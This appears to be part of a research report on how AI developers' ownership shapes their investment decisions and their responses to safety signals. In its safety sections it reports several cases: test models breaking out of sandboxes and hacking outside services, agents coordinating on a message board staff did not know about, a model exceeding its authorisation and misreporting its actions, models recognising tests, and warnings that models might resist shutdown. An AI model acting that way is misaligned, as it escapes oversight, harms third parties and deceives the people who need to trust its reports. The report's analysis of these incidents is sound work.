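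Meta's sales explain this difference better than its ownership. In 2022 its revenue fell by 1% and its profit by 41%. In the third quarter of 2025 revenue was 26% higher than a year earlier. In Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), Zuckerberg argued that if very advanced AI took longer to arrive than he hoped, Meta could use the spare computing power in its existing business. In the worst case, he said, it would "just slow building new infrastructure for some period".

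The share price may still have influenced Zuckerberg in 2022, when it fell much further. Meta paid its staff $12 billion in shares that year. An engineer owed $300,000 in shares receives 1,000 of them at a price of $300 but 3,000 at $100. A large fall therefore forces even a controlling founder, whom nobody can vote out, to choose between diluting the company's owners, paying staff in cash and employing fewer people.

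In 2026 shareholders who had no hope of winning a vote used a lawsuit to delay Meta's fundraising. On November 23 Meta agreed not to issue its new non-voting shares until a court had heard the lawsuit against them, in a trial due to start in April 2027. The agreement also delays the $60 billion gradual share sale, according to CNA's *Meta pauses Class C share issuance amid shareholder lawsuit* (2026). That sale accounts for almost two-thirds of the money Meta planned to raise.

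### Customers' demand

The companies that sell computing power had good reason to keep building. In the third quarter of 2026, sales grew 39% at Amazon's cloud business, 48% at Microsoft's and 103% at Google's. Google said customers wanted more capacity than it could supply. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expected growth of more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

Market signals from their older businesses were weaker. Amazon's online store sales grew only 2%, and its advertising business grew at the slowest rate since it began reporting the figure in 2022. These companies followed cloud sales, and would have been more cautious if they had followed total sales.

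Cloud sales are a less independent signal of demand than they appear, because some of the biggest buyers are AI developers that spend investors' money. OpenAI, for example, loses money and is a big customer of Microsoft. If investors stopped funding OpenAI, Microsoft would lose some of the demand that justifies its data centres. A rise in the cost of capital can therefore cause a fall in demand a few months later, and a cloud provider that waits for its sales to weaken may respond too late.

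Meta doesn't have a large cloud business to measure demand for AI, so Zuckerberg judged demand by how many people used the AI app Muse. Meta responded by investing more, although Muse was still losing money. The app uses so much computing power that Meta expects to profit from it only after making it far cheaper to run. Zuckerberg could rely on usage because Meta's advertising business pays for the losses and nobody can dismiss him if he is wrong.

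Anthropic also responded strongly to demand when it bought the expensive short-term capacity. The number of its customers spending at least $100,000 a year had grown from about 1,500 to 11,900 in nine months. Both companies were private, but Anthropic was about to list and OpenAI had put off listing. OpenAI cut prices in response to losing business customers, and sold adverts to bring in other income. OpenAI needed customers and Anthropic needed capacity, so their different responses don't show that one kind of ownership makes a developer more responsive.

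### DeepSeek and the race

In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best public model at reasoning, and let anyone download it. DeepSeek had reported spending less than $6 million on computing for the final training run of the model R1 was built on. On January 27 Nvidia's shares fell 17%, which erased almost $600 billion of its market value.

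Investors feared that developers would need fewer chips, but Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that people would use AI more as it became cheaper. Either could be right, depending on how much use grows. If the computing power needed for a task falls by 90% and people ask for five times as many tasks, demand for chips halves. If they ask for fifteen times as many, demand rises by half.

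The large companies acted as if Nadella was right. Three days before Nvidia's shares fell, Meta announced a plan to invest $60–65 billion in 2025, and by October it expected to spend $70–72 billion. Alphabet announced a plan of $75 billion about a week after the fall and had raised it to $91–93 billion by October. Amazon raised its plan from about $100 billion to about $125 billion. All three companies raised their plans by between a tenth and a quarter, although founders controlled Meta and Alphabet but not Amazon.

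OpenAI was private and had no share price to protect, but it responded quickly too. Altman called DeepSeek's model impressive and said that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Four days after Nvidia's fall, OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, and let people use it for free. It had said in December that the model would be ready around the end of January, so DeepSeek probably influenced the price and publicity more than the release date.

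This is consistent with a race, since every developer responded strongly to a rival, whatever its ownership. But the companies may have raised their budgets anyway because their customers were asking for more. DeepSeek's release does not seem to have made any of them build less.

### Zhipu and MiniMax after listing

Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, ten months before Anthropic listed. Zhipu spent about seven times its revenue on research in 2024, and MiniMax spent more than three times its revenue in the first nine months of 2025. If a company were under pressure to improve its earnings, research would be the obvious thing to cut.

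Neither Zhipu nor MiniMax slowed its releases in the first months after listing. Zhipu released major versions of its GLM model in July, September and December 2025, and GLM-5 in February 2026. MiniMax released new models in October and December 2025 and in February and March 2026. Both companies must have been developing their February models before they listed, so those releases show only that listing didn't interrupt the work.

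Zhipu also raised the price of its subscription for programmers by at least 30% in February. It had a popular new model and too few chips to meet demand, so it might have raised prices even as a private company, though it may also have wanted to please its new shareholders. Listing also brought in money that each company needed for research, which makes it hard to tell whether public shareholders changed the companies' priorities. Revenue was growing so quickly that research budgets would probably have risen without a listing.

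### Do the earlier studies fit?

The gas study found that listed producers responded more to an expensive opportunity because they could raise money more easily. That fits Meta and Alphabet, which could sell tens of billions of dollars of shares in a falling market. It fits OpenAI less well, since private investors committed even more to it in March 2026. However, OpenAI's difficulty raising money in the autumn suggests that private funding becomes scarce sooner than funding from public markets.

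The study of matched companies found that investment responded weakly to sales growth at most listed companies but strongly at the largest tenth. Meta resembles that largest tenth. Its planned investment for 2023 was about 17% of its assets, after a year in which sales fell by 1%. Its planned investment for 2026 is about 46% of the assets it had in late 2025, when sales were growing by 26%. Planned investment therefore rose by 29 percentage points of assets while sales growth rose by 27 points. That is a slope of about 1.1, compared with 0.162 for the largest listed companies in the study.

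That comparison is rough, because two observations of one company can't separate the effect of sales growth from the arrival of a new technology, and the study measured investment differently. Zuckerberg was also investing for sales he expected in several years, so a calculation based on current sales makes his investment look like an extreme response to this year's growth. Still, Meta doesn't seem to be an unresponsive listed company.

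Zhipu and MiniMax are closer to the small listed companies that responded weakly in the matched sample, but they don't seem to have become unresponsive. However, most companies in that sample had been listed for years, whereas these two had just raised money to grow. The census study of newly listed companies would predict several years of strong responses followed by a fading advantage, so ten months is too short to tell which study fits these two companies better.

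A boom also hides differences between companies, because if demand is strong enough, cautious and reckless owners will both build as fast as suppliers allow. The publicly listed developers are mostly the oldest and richest, so any advantage they have could come from wealth rather than from being listed. A dozen developers also don't provide a dozen independent observations, because they watch each other closely and a single rumour about Nvidia can affect all of them at once.

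The companies that moved their listings to 2027 could eventually provide a better test. Researchers may be able to use the fall of 2026 to repeat Bernstein's comparison with AI companies, if enough of the companies that postponed would otherwise have listed, and if those companies stay private long enough to compare.

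## How have AI developers responded to safety signals?

AI developers reacted to customers and rivals in much the same way, whoever owned them, but their reactions to safety signals in 2026 varied more. OpenAI paused training twice and withheld a new model. Anthropic called on the whole industry to slow down but wouldn't slow down alone. xAI and Meta changed their products mainly after governments or journalists drew attention to the harm.

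### OpenAI's August slowdown

In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services. Before the attack, OpenAI's agents had cooperated for months by leaving notes on a message board that its staff didn't know about, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI had closely monitored only the work it considered riskiest. Managers can't respond to a signal they haven't seen, but ownership may affect how much they spend on looking for one.

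| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI learned | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| July | Models under test had hacked outside companies | Stopped research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, then restarted them case by case |
| August | Astra, an unreleased model, might be dangerously good at hacking | Paused one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold |
| September 3 | Astra had reached the top danger level for hacking | Released it as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger safeguards |
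| Late September | An agent in training had found a gap in the limits on internet access | Paused training of its most capable models |
| September 28 | GPT-6.1 Astra misled users more than its predecessor | Withheld it |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra had also reached the top danger level for hacking | Released it, with more monitoring |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the August slowdown to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that Astra might be "Critical", the top danger level in OpenAI's safety framework. Forlini reports that the framework had committed the company to pausing development at that level. OpenAI's managers were therefore at least partly following a rule they had written before they knew its consequences.

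Experts told *Fortune* that investigating the attack used between $4 million and $15 million of computing power. OpenAI was losing about $135 million a day at the time, so even the higher figure was less than three hours of losses. The new monitoring is a larger, permanent cost. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing bill for the work it covers, or $200 million for every $1 billion. Training also fell behind schedule.

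OpenAI slowed down when it had commercial reasons not to. The Chinese news site Yicai reported that week that OpenAI's revenue had grown by 18% between the first and second quarters, to $6.7 billion, and that some shareholders were disappointed because Anthropic's had passed $11.5 billion. Yicai also quoted sceptics who suspected that a company could use a safety pause to explain away a disappointing training run. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is doing this.

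Altman said the pause would affect later releases more than the next ones. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT-6 Astra 16 days after the company announced the slowdown. The release didn't necessarily break the framework, because the pause was meant to build safeguards. But the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra launched unprompted cyberattacks in simulations far more often than two earlier models, according to AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). The institute published this finding more than three weeks after the release.

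### The model OpenAI withheld

OpenAI held off on releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October, after tests in which it did more than users had authorised and was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. She described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and stopping it from giving up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at persisting.

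Withholding GPT-6.1 cost OpenAI more than the August pause did, because the company gave up a planned launch while it was losing business customers to Anthropic. OpenAI released its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, two and a half to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 would have come out. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion. If a new model would have raised that by a tenth, the delay cost between $240 million and $670 million in sales.

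As far as the public knows, OpenAI's managers made the decision to withhold the model. The foundation's safety committee could have ordered it, and managers may have expected it to, but nobody has reported that it did. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI will hold back a model that fails a test. It is weaker evidence that the foundation's control led to the decision, because a model that deceives its users is also a bad product, and a company that cared only about profit might have withheld it too.

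Such a company faces a harder choice when customers want a model that could also help criminals attack other people. GPT-6.2 Astra is a better example of this. OpenAI rated it Critical for hacking and High for its ability to speed up the development of AI, the first time one of its publicly released models had reached that level, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI released it with more monitoring and stricter filters. Those safeguards may have been enough, but outsiders have to rely largely on OpenAI's judgment.

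OpenAI was also slow to tell people about its incidents. Altman admitted in September that it had "not been as fast as we would have liked", according to Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026). The company apologised to Australia for not promptly sharing what it knew about its agents' unauthorised access to government websites.

The problem may extend beyond OpenAI. Both it and Anthropic were working with outside researchers to examine tens of thousands of incidents, many still undisclosed, according to *Axios* (Report, 2026), a news agency's summary of Axios's reporting. Both companies were private at the time, but a listing wouldn't have forced them to publish every incident, because stock market rules require companies to disclose only what matters to investors.

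### Would a listing add pressure?

On September 11, Altman ruled out listing OpenAI in 2026. At the end of the month, he said that going public while the company was adapting to more capable models could push it to put investors' expectations ahead of safety (Raj, 2026, *OpenAI won't go public until its AI models are safe*). This fits Stein's model, in which managers who are about to sell shares have more reason to care about the current share price.

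But the model applies to any sale of shares, and OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors that same week. Futurism reported that Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* journalist, said slowing down was already going to be hard because the companies had raised so much money, and would get much harder once they were listed. Investors had put more than $180 billion into OpenAI, according to Garfinkle's *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026), and they would now wait longer to cash out. Private shareholders had also complained about OpenAI's growth during the August slowdown.

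The postponement changed OpenAI's plans less than it seemed to. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, had told staff that the company would be listed in 2027, possibly earlier if business improved, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026). Altman therefore gave up only the option of listing early. That option may have been valuable, since Anthropic's listing that autumn raised about six times as much as OpenAI's private round. But OpenAI might have struggled to match Anthropic, which was growing faster.

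Altman also said it would be "kind of bad for the world" if OpenAI waited too long to go public. He apparently expects the pressure to ease once OpenAI can make confident claims about safety. But he also expects models to keep getting more capable. If a dangerous new ability appears after the listing, OpenAI will face the same pressure and won't be able to postpone it by delaying the listing.

### Anthropic's call for a slowdown

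Anthropic received warnings similar to OpenAI's. In July it disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during testing. The UK's AI Security Institute then documented 19 unsanctioned actions by models during hacking tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). In August Anthropic paused some hacking tests and some of its riskiest training environments. Like OpenAI, it restarted most training after improving its monitoring.

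On September 12 Amodei wrote that developers "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days later and filed publicly for its IPO in October. Berkowitz and Phifer (2026), in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*, had suggested that Altman's decision to postpone OpenAI's IPO put pressure on Amodei to postpone Anthropic's.

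His position is less contradictory than it looks, because a developer that would lose by delaying alone can sensibly ask for an agreement to slow down and keep developing until it gets one. thezvi concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but won't slow down unless the whole industry does. This makes Anthropic's response to safety signals depend heavily on its rivals, including Musk and Zuckerberg, whom nobody can outvote at their own companies.

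Governments can also impose a delay. After the American government acted against Anthropic's models in June 2026, the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might hesitate before its next release, for fear that a similar order would cost it billions in revenue. Such an order would affect a developer regardless of who owned it.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages of its prospectus to risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's earlier one, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "existential risks to humanity" and that its models might resist being shut down or develop too quickly for it to evaluate them. It also disclosed that models sometimes recognise when they are being tested, which limits what the tests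 can show, as Wang and Soni reported in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026).

A long list of risks in a prospectus is weak evidence of caution, because shareholders may sue a company that leaves one out. The newsletter The State of AI argues that Anthropic's prospectus still matters because the company is legally liable for what it tells buyers of its shares, whereas it could previously talk about extinction with few consequences. That liability gives managers a reason to describe a danger but not to reduce it.

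Anthropic told investors that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models is inherent to staying at the frontier, and that its safety measures could slow it down compared with competitors that don't adopt similar ones. More than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. If Anthropic paused releases for six months, many customers would keep using the older models, so it wouldn't lose 80% of its sales, but customers who want the best model could leave for a rival.

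Anthropic didn't disclose how much it spends on safety. Wang and Soni note that the company earlier reported using about 6% of its research computing for safety during one week in July. In the first half of 2026, it spent about $6.5 billion on computing that didn't serve customers. If all of that was research and the week was typical, safety work used about $390 million of computing in six months, or 2.4% of revenue. This is only a rough estimate, because it leaves out staff costs and some ordinary research makes models safer.

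David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, criticised Anthropic for asking investors to fund a race while admitting that the technology could outpace safety, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, points out in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026) that Anthropic's prospectus covers harm to outsiders only where it could become a cost to the company, and he proposes a separate statement of the risks to the public. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must already report on how it serves the people its conduct affects, but he finds that its reports describe effort more than results.

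The argument for the listing is that it brought Anthropic money and scrutiny without giving investors control. No new shareholder can force Anthropic to release a model, and the extra money would make a long delay easier to survive. But Anthropic has told investors that it doesn't plan to delay alone, so the money will mostly pay for more computing power.

AI developers' financial disclosures have so far included few numbers about safety. When American mine owners had to include their safety records in their financial reports, investors could compare violations from year to year. Anthropic's prospectus has no such counts. Shareholders can read that a model might "conceal or manipulate information", but not whether this happens more or less often than it did a year ago.

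### Grok's harmful output and Meta's settlement

xAI received two conspicuous safety signals while it was a private company under Musk's control. In July 2025, after a change to its instructions, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler on the social network X. xAI deleted posts, apologised and withdrew the instructions within days. It released its next model, Grok 4, the day after the incident.

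Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that xAI released Grok 4 without a report on its safety tests, despite having committed to share the results. Grok 4 also scored above the hacking-test thresholds in a draft of xAI's safety framework. The final version, published a month later, had no such thresholds.

In late December 2025 people began using Grok to undress women and children in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. On January 9 xAI limited the feature on X to paying subscribers. It blocked such edits of real people on January 14, after Indonesia and Malaysia had cut off access to Grok and the British regulator had opened an investigation.

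Musk could have switched the feature off on the first day without anyone's approval. xAI would have lost little revenue, because it could have kept selling everything else. Private investors don't seem to have pressed him, since xAI announced a $20 billion funding round on January 6, during the scandal. In September Musk joined the calls for slower AI development, so a founder can worry about extreme risks and still be slow to stop everyday harm.

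Meta is publicly traded, but its other shareholders could not outvote Zuckerberg on child safety. He owns about 13% of the shares, so if Meta pays the full $18 billion of its child-safety settlement, he will bear about $2.3 billion of the loss and the other shareholders will bear the rest.

Meta responded faster to the press than to its shareholders, whose years of pressure had achieved little. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta removed the passage within days of Reuters asking about it, and in January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters.

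Zuckerberg and Musk both responded mainly to outside pressure, although Meta was publicly traded and Musk's company was private. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that control by one founder matters more here than whether a company is publicly traded. Meta's case also shows the limits of the scrutiny that public trading brings, because the company published accounts and faced questions from shareholders throughout but still responded mainly to outside pressure.

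### Staff warnings

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who stayed at Anthropic, put the chance at more than 10% within ten years.

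The companies' heads responded within days. Altman told staff that OpenAI was open to slowing its most advanced work, and ruled out a 2026 listing. He told *Fortune* that taking a 10% chance of killing everybody was unacceptable. Amodei published his essay and promised permanent access for outside evaluators.

Coxon's employers already knew most of what was in his warning, because safety experts had signed a public letter after the Hugging Face attack that called for slower development. But the warning gave the public new information, and the executives had to respond. A resignation can therefore help turn a safety signal into pressure on a company's reputation, as an article about an injured worker does.

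The decisions that followed were more modest than the statements. The evaluators' access was a real concession, but Anthropic still released Opus and went public. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results. Coxon told the *Wall Street Journal* that Anthropic's safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving, so he blamed competition at least as much as his employer's motives.

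Staff don't always push for caution. In 2023, for example, OpenAI's employees helped force Sam Altman's return as CEO. Whether employees' power makes a company safer depends on their beliefs and their equity in it.

In September 2026, 22 experts urged governments to place auditors inside AI companies and set concrete safety requirements, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026). They included senior staff at three developers with different owners: Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Microsoft chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz. Their support suggests they may doubt that ownership structure alone would make a company stop when it should.

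Their paper also gives a reason to expect fewer staff warnings in future. The share of Anthropic's in-house AI research that its AI systems completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% in the five months to August 2026. As people do less of the work themselves, fewer will be able to notice when something is wrong.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Some safety frameworks let a developer relax its precautions if a competitor does. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

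Anthropic's framework changed in the same direction. In 2023, when investors valued the company at about $4 billion, it promised to pause development if its models outran its ability to keep them safe. In February 2026, it dropped that promise and published safety goals that it will grade itself on, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. The new version provides for a delay only if Anthropic's leaders believe both that the company is ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Anthropic was private at the time, so the stock market can't have forced the change, though its managers might have been considering a future listing.

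Such clauses have a reasonable purpose. Holding back may achieve little once a rival has released an equally dangerous model, and a developer that loses its customers also loses its influence over rules and standards.

Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry. Suppose five developers each accept a model that is up to 10% riskier than the riskiest one on the market. If they release models in turn and each goes to its limit, the fifth model will be 61% riskier than the riskiest model at the start, though no developer has broken its rule. OpenAI requires itself to stay more protective than the rival, which would prevent this as long as it judges the rival's safeguards correctly.

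The developer decides whether a rival's model is comparable, and it has a financial interest in the answer. An owner who has promised suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars would find it harder to interpret the clause strictly than one who doesn't need the sales.

### Safety ratings by owner

Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded the wider safety practices of eight developers in the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index. The table shows both sets of results alongside each company's ownership at the time.

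| Company | Ownership when rated | Framework score | Safety index grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Private, with a trust | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | Private, controlled by a foundation | 33% | C+ |
| G42 (Abu Dhabi) | Private | 24% | Not graded |
| Meta | Listed, one controlling founder | 21% | D |
| Google DeepMind | Part of a listed company with two controlling founders | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | Listed, no controlling owner | 18% | Not graded |
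| Amazon | Listed, no controlling owner | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | Private, one controlling founder | 16% | D |
| Nvidia | Listed, no controlling owner | 16% | Not graded |
| Magic | Private | 11% | Not graded |
| Naver (South Korea) | Listed | 10% | Not graded |
| Cohere | Private | 8% | Not graded |
| Zhipu | Private | No framework | D |
| DeepSeek | Private | No framework | D |
| Alibaba | Listed | No framework | D− |

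The six private companies with frameworks scored 21% on average, and the six listed companies scored 17%. Anthropic and OpenAI account for the whole difference, because the other four private companies averaged 15%. Private companies had both the highest and lowest scores. Even the highest scores were low, though a company that adopted its peers' strongest commitment on each criterion would have scored 54%.

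Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written promises, not their actions. This favours Meta, whose framework describes specific ways its models could cause disasters, over Google DeepMind, whose language is vaguer. AI Lab Watch, which looks at a wider range of behaviour, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, helped G42 write its framework. Anthropic's score predates the version of its framework that dropped the promise to pause.

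Anthropic scored highest on governance, at 49%, and was the only company to describe in detail an executive with specific responsibility for risk. Its ownership structure, which includes a trust, might explain this, but so might its founders' concern about safety. That concern led them to leave OpenAI, set up the trust and write a detailed framework, so Anthropic would have both the trust and the framework even if the trust had no effect.

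OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit partly because they feared what a profit-seeking company might do with powerful AI. Developers whose founders worried less chose ordinary ownership and wrote shorter safety commitments. Because ownership and founders' beliefs are correlated, comparing companies can't separate their effects on how developers respond to safety signals.

More careful statistics can't separate the effects of the companies' differences, because there are only 15 companies in the table. They differ in whether they are listed, whether a founder controls them, whether a nonprofit has a say, whether they need outside money, how rich they are and which country they work in. Even if each of these were a yes-or-no difference, there would be 64 possible combinations. Chance could also plausibly explain why private companies got the top two scores. If ownership had nothing to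 do with the scores, the two best of the 12 would both be private about 23% of the time.

### Which changes would be informative?

Following one company through a change of owner is more useful than comparing different companies, because the founders' beliefs usually change little. The coal mine studies are strong because they used this method. Several AI developers have recently changed their ownership or plan to.

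Anthropic's stock market listing is the clearest test of whether going public changes how a developer responds to safety signals. The same founders control the company before and after, so a change in how long it delays risky models could be due to the listing. But its models are also becoming more capable, which would change its behaviour anyway. To separate the two effects, researchers could compare Anthropic with OpenAI, which faces similar risks and will stay private until at least 2027. When OpenAI lists, they could repeat the test with Anthropic as the comparison.

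SpaceX bought xAI and then went public in June 2026. Musk controlled the developer throughout, so any change in its response to harmful output would probably come from disclosure, lawsuits or outside shareholders. Zhipu and MiniMax also went public in 2026 under their existing founders. Both had promised to publish a safety framework after a summit in Seoul in 2024, and neither had done so when Stelling and colleagues checked. If they publish one soon after listing, investor scrutiny might be part of the reason, but new laws could have the same effect.

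The departure of Anthropic's founders would be the most direct test of whether beliefs or ownership shape the company's decisions. Anthropic would still be listed and have a trust, but different people would choose the other directors. If its decisions then changed sharply, the founders probably mattered more than the structure.

All these comparisons need a record of ordinary decisions as well as dramatic ones. The public hears about a failed test when a company withholds a model, but rarely when managers see a worrying result and release the model anyway. A study based on announced delays would make developers look more responsive than they are. The evaluators Anthropic has promised to admit could keep a fuller record, if their terms allow them to publish it. Anthropic could also publish every quarter the share of its research computing that goes to safety. It has given that figure for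 only one week, four months before its shares began trading.
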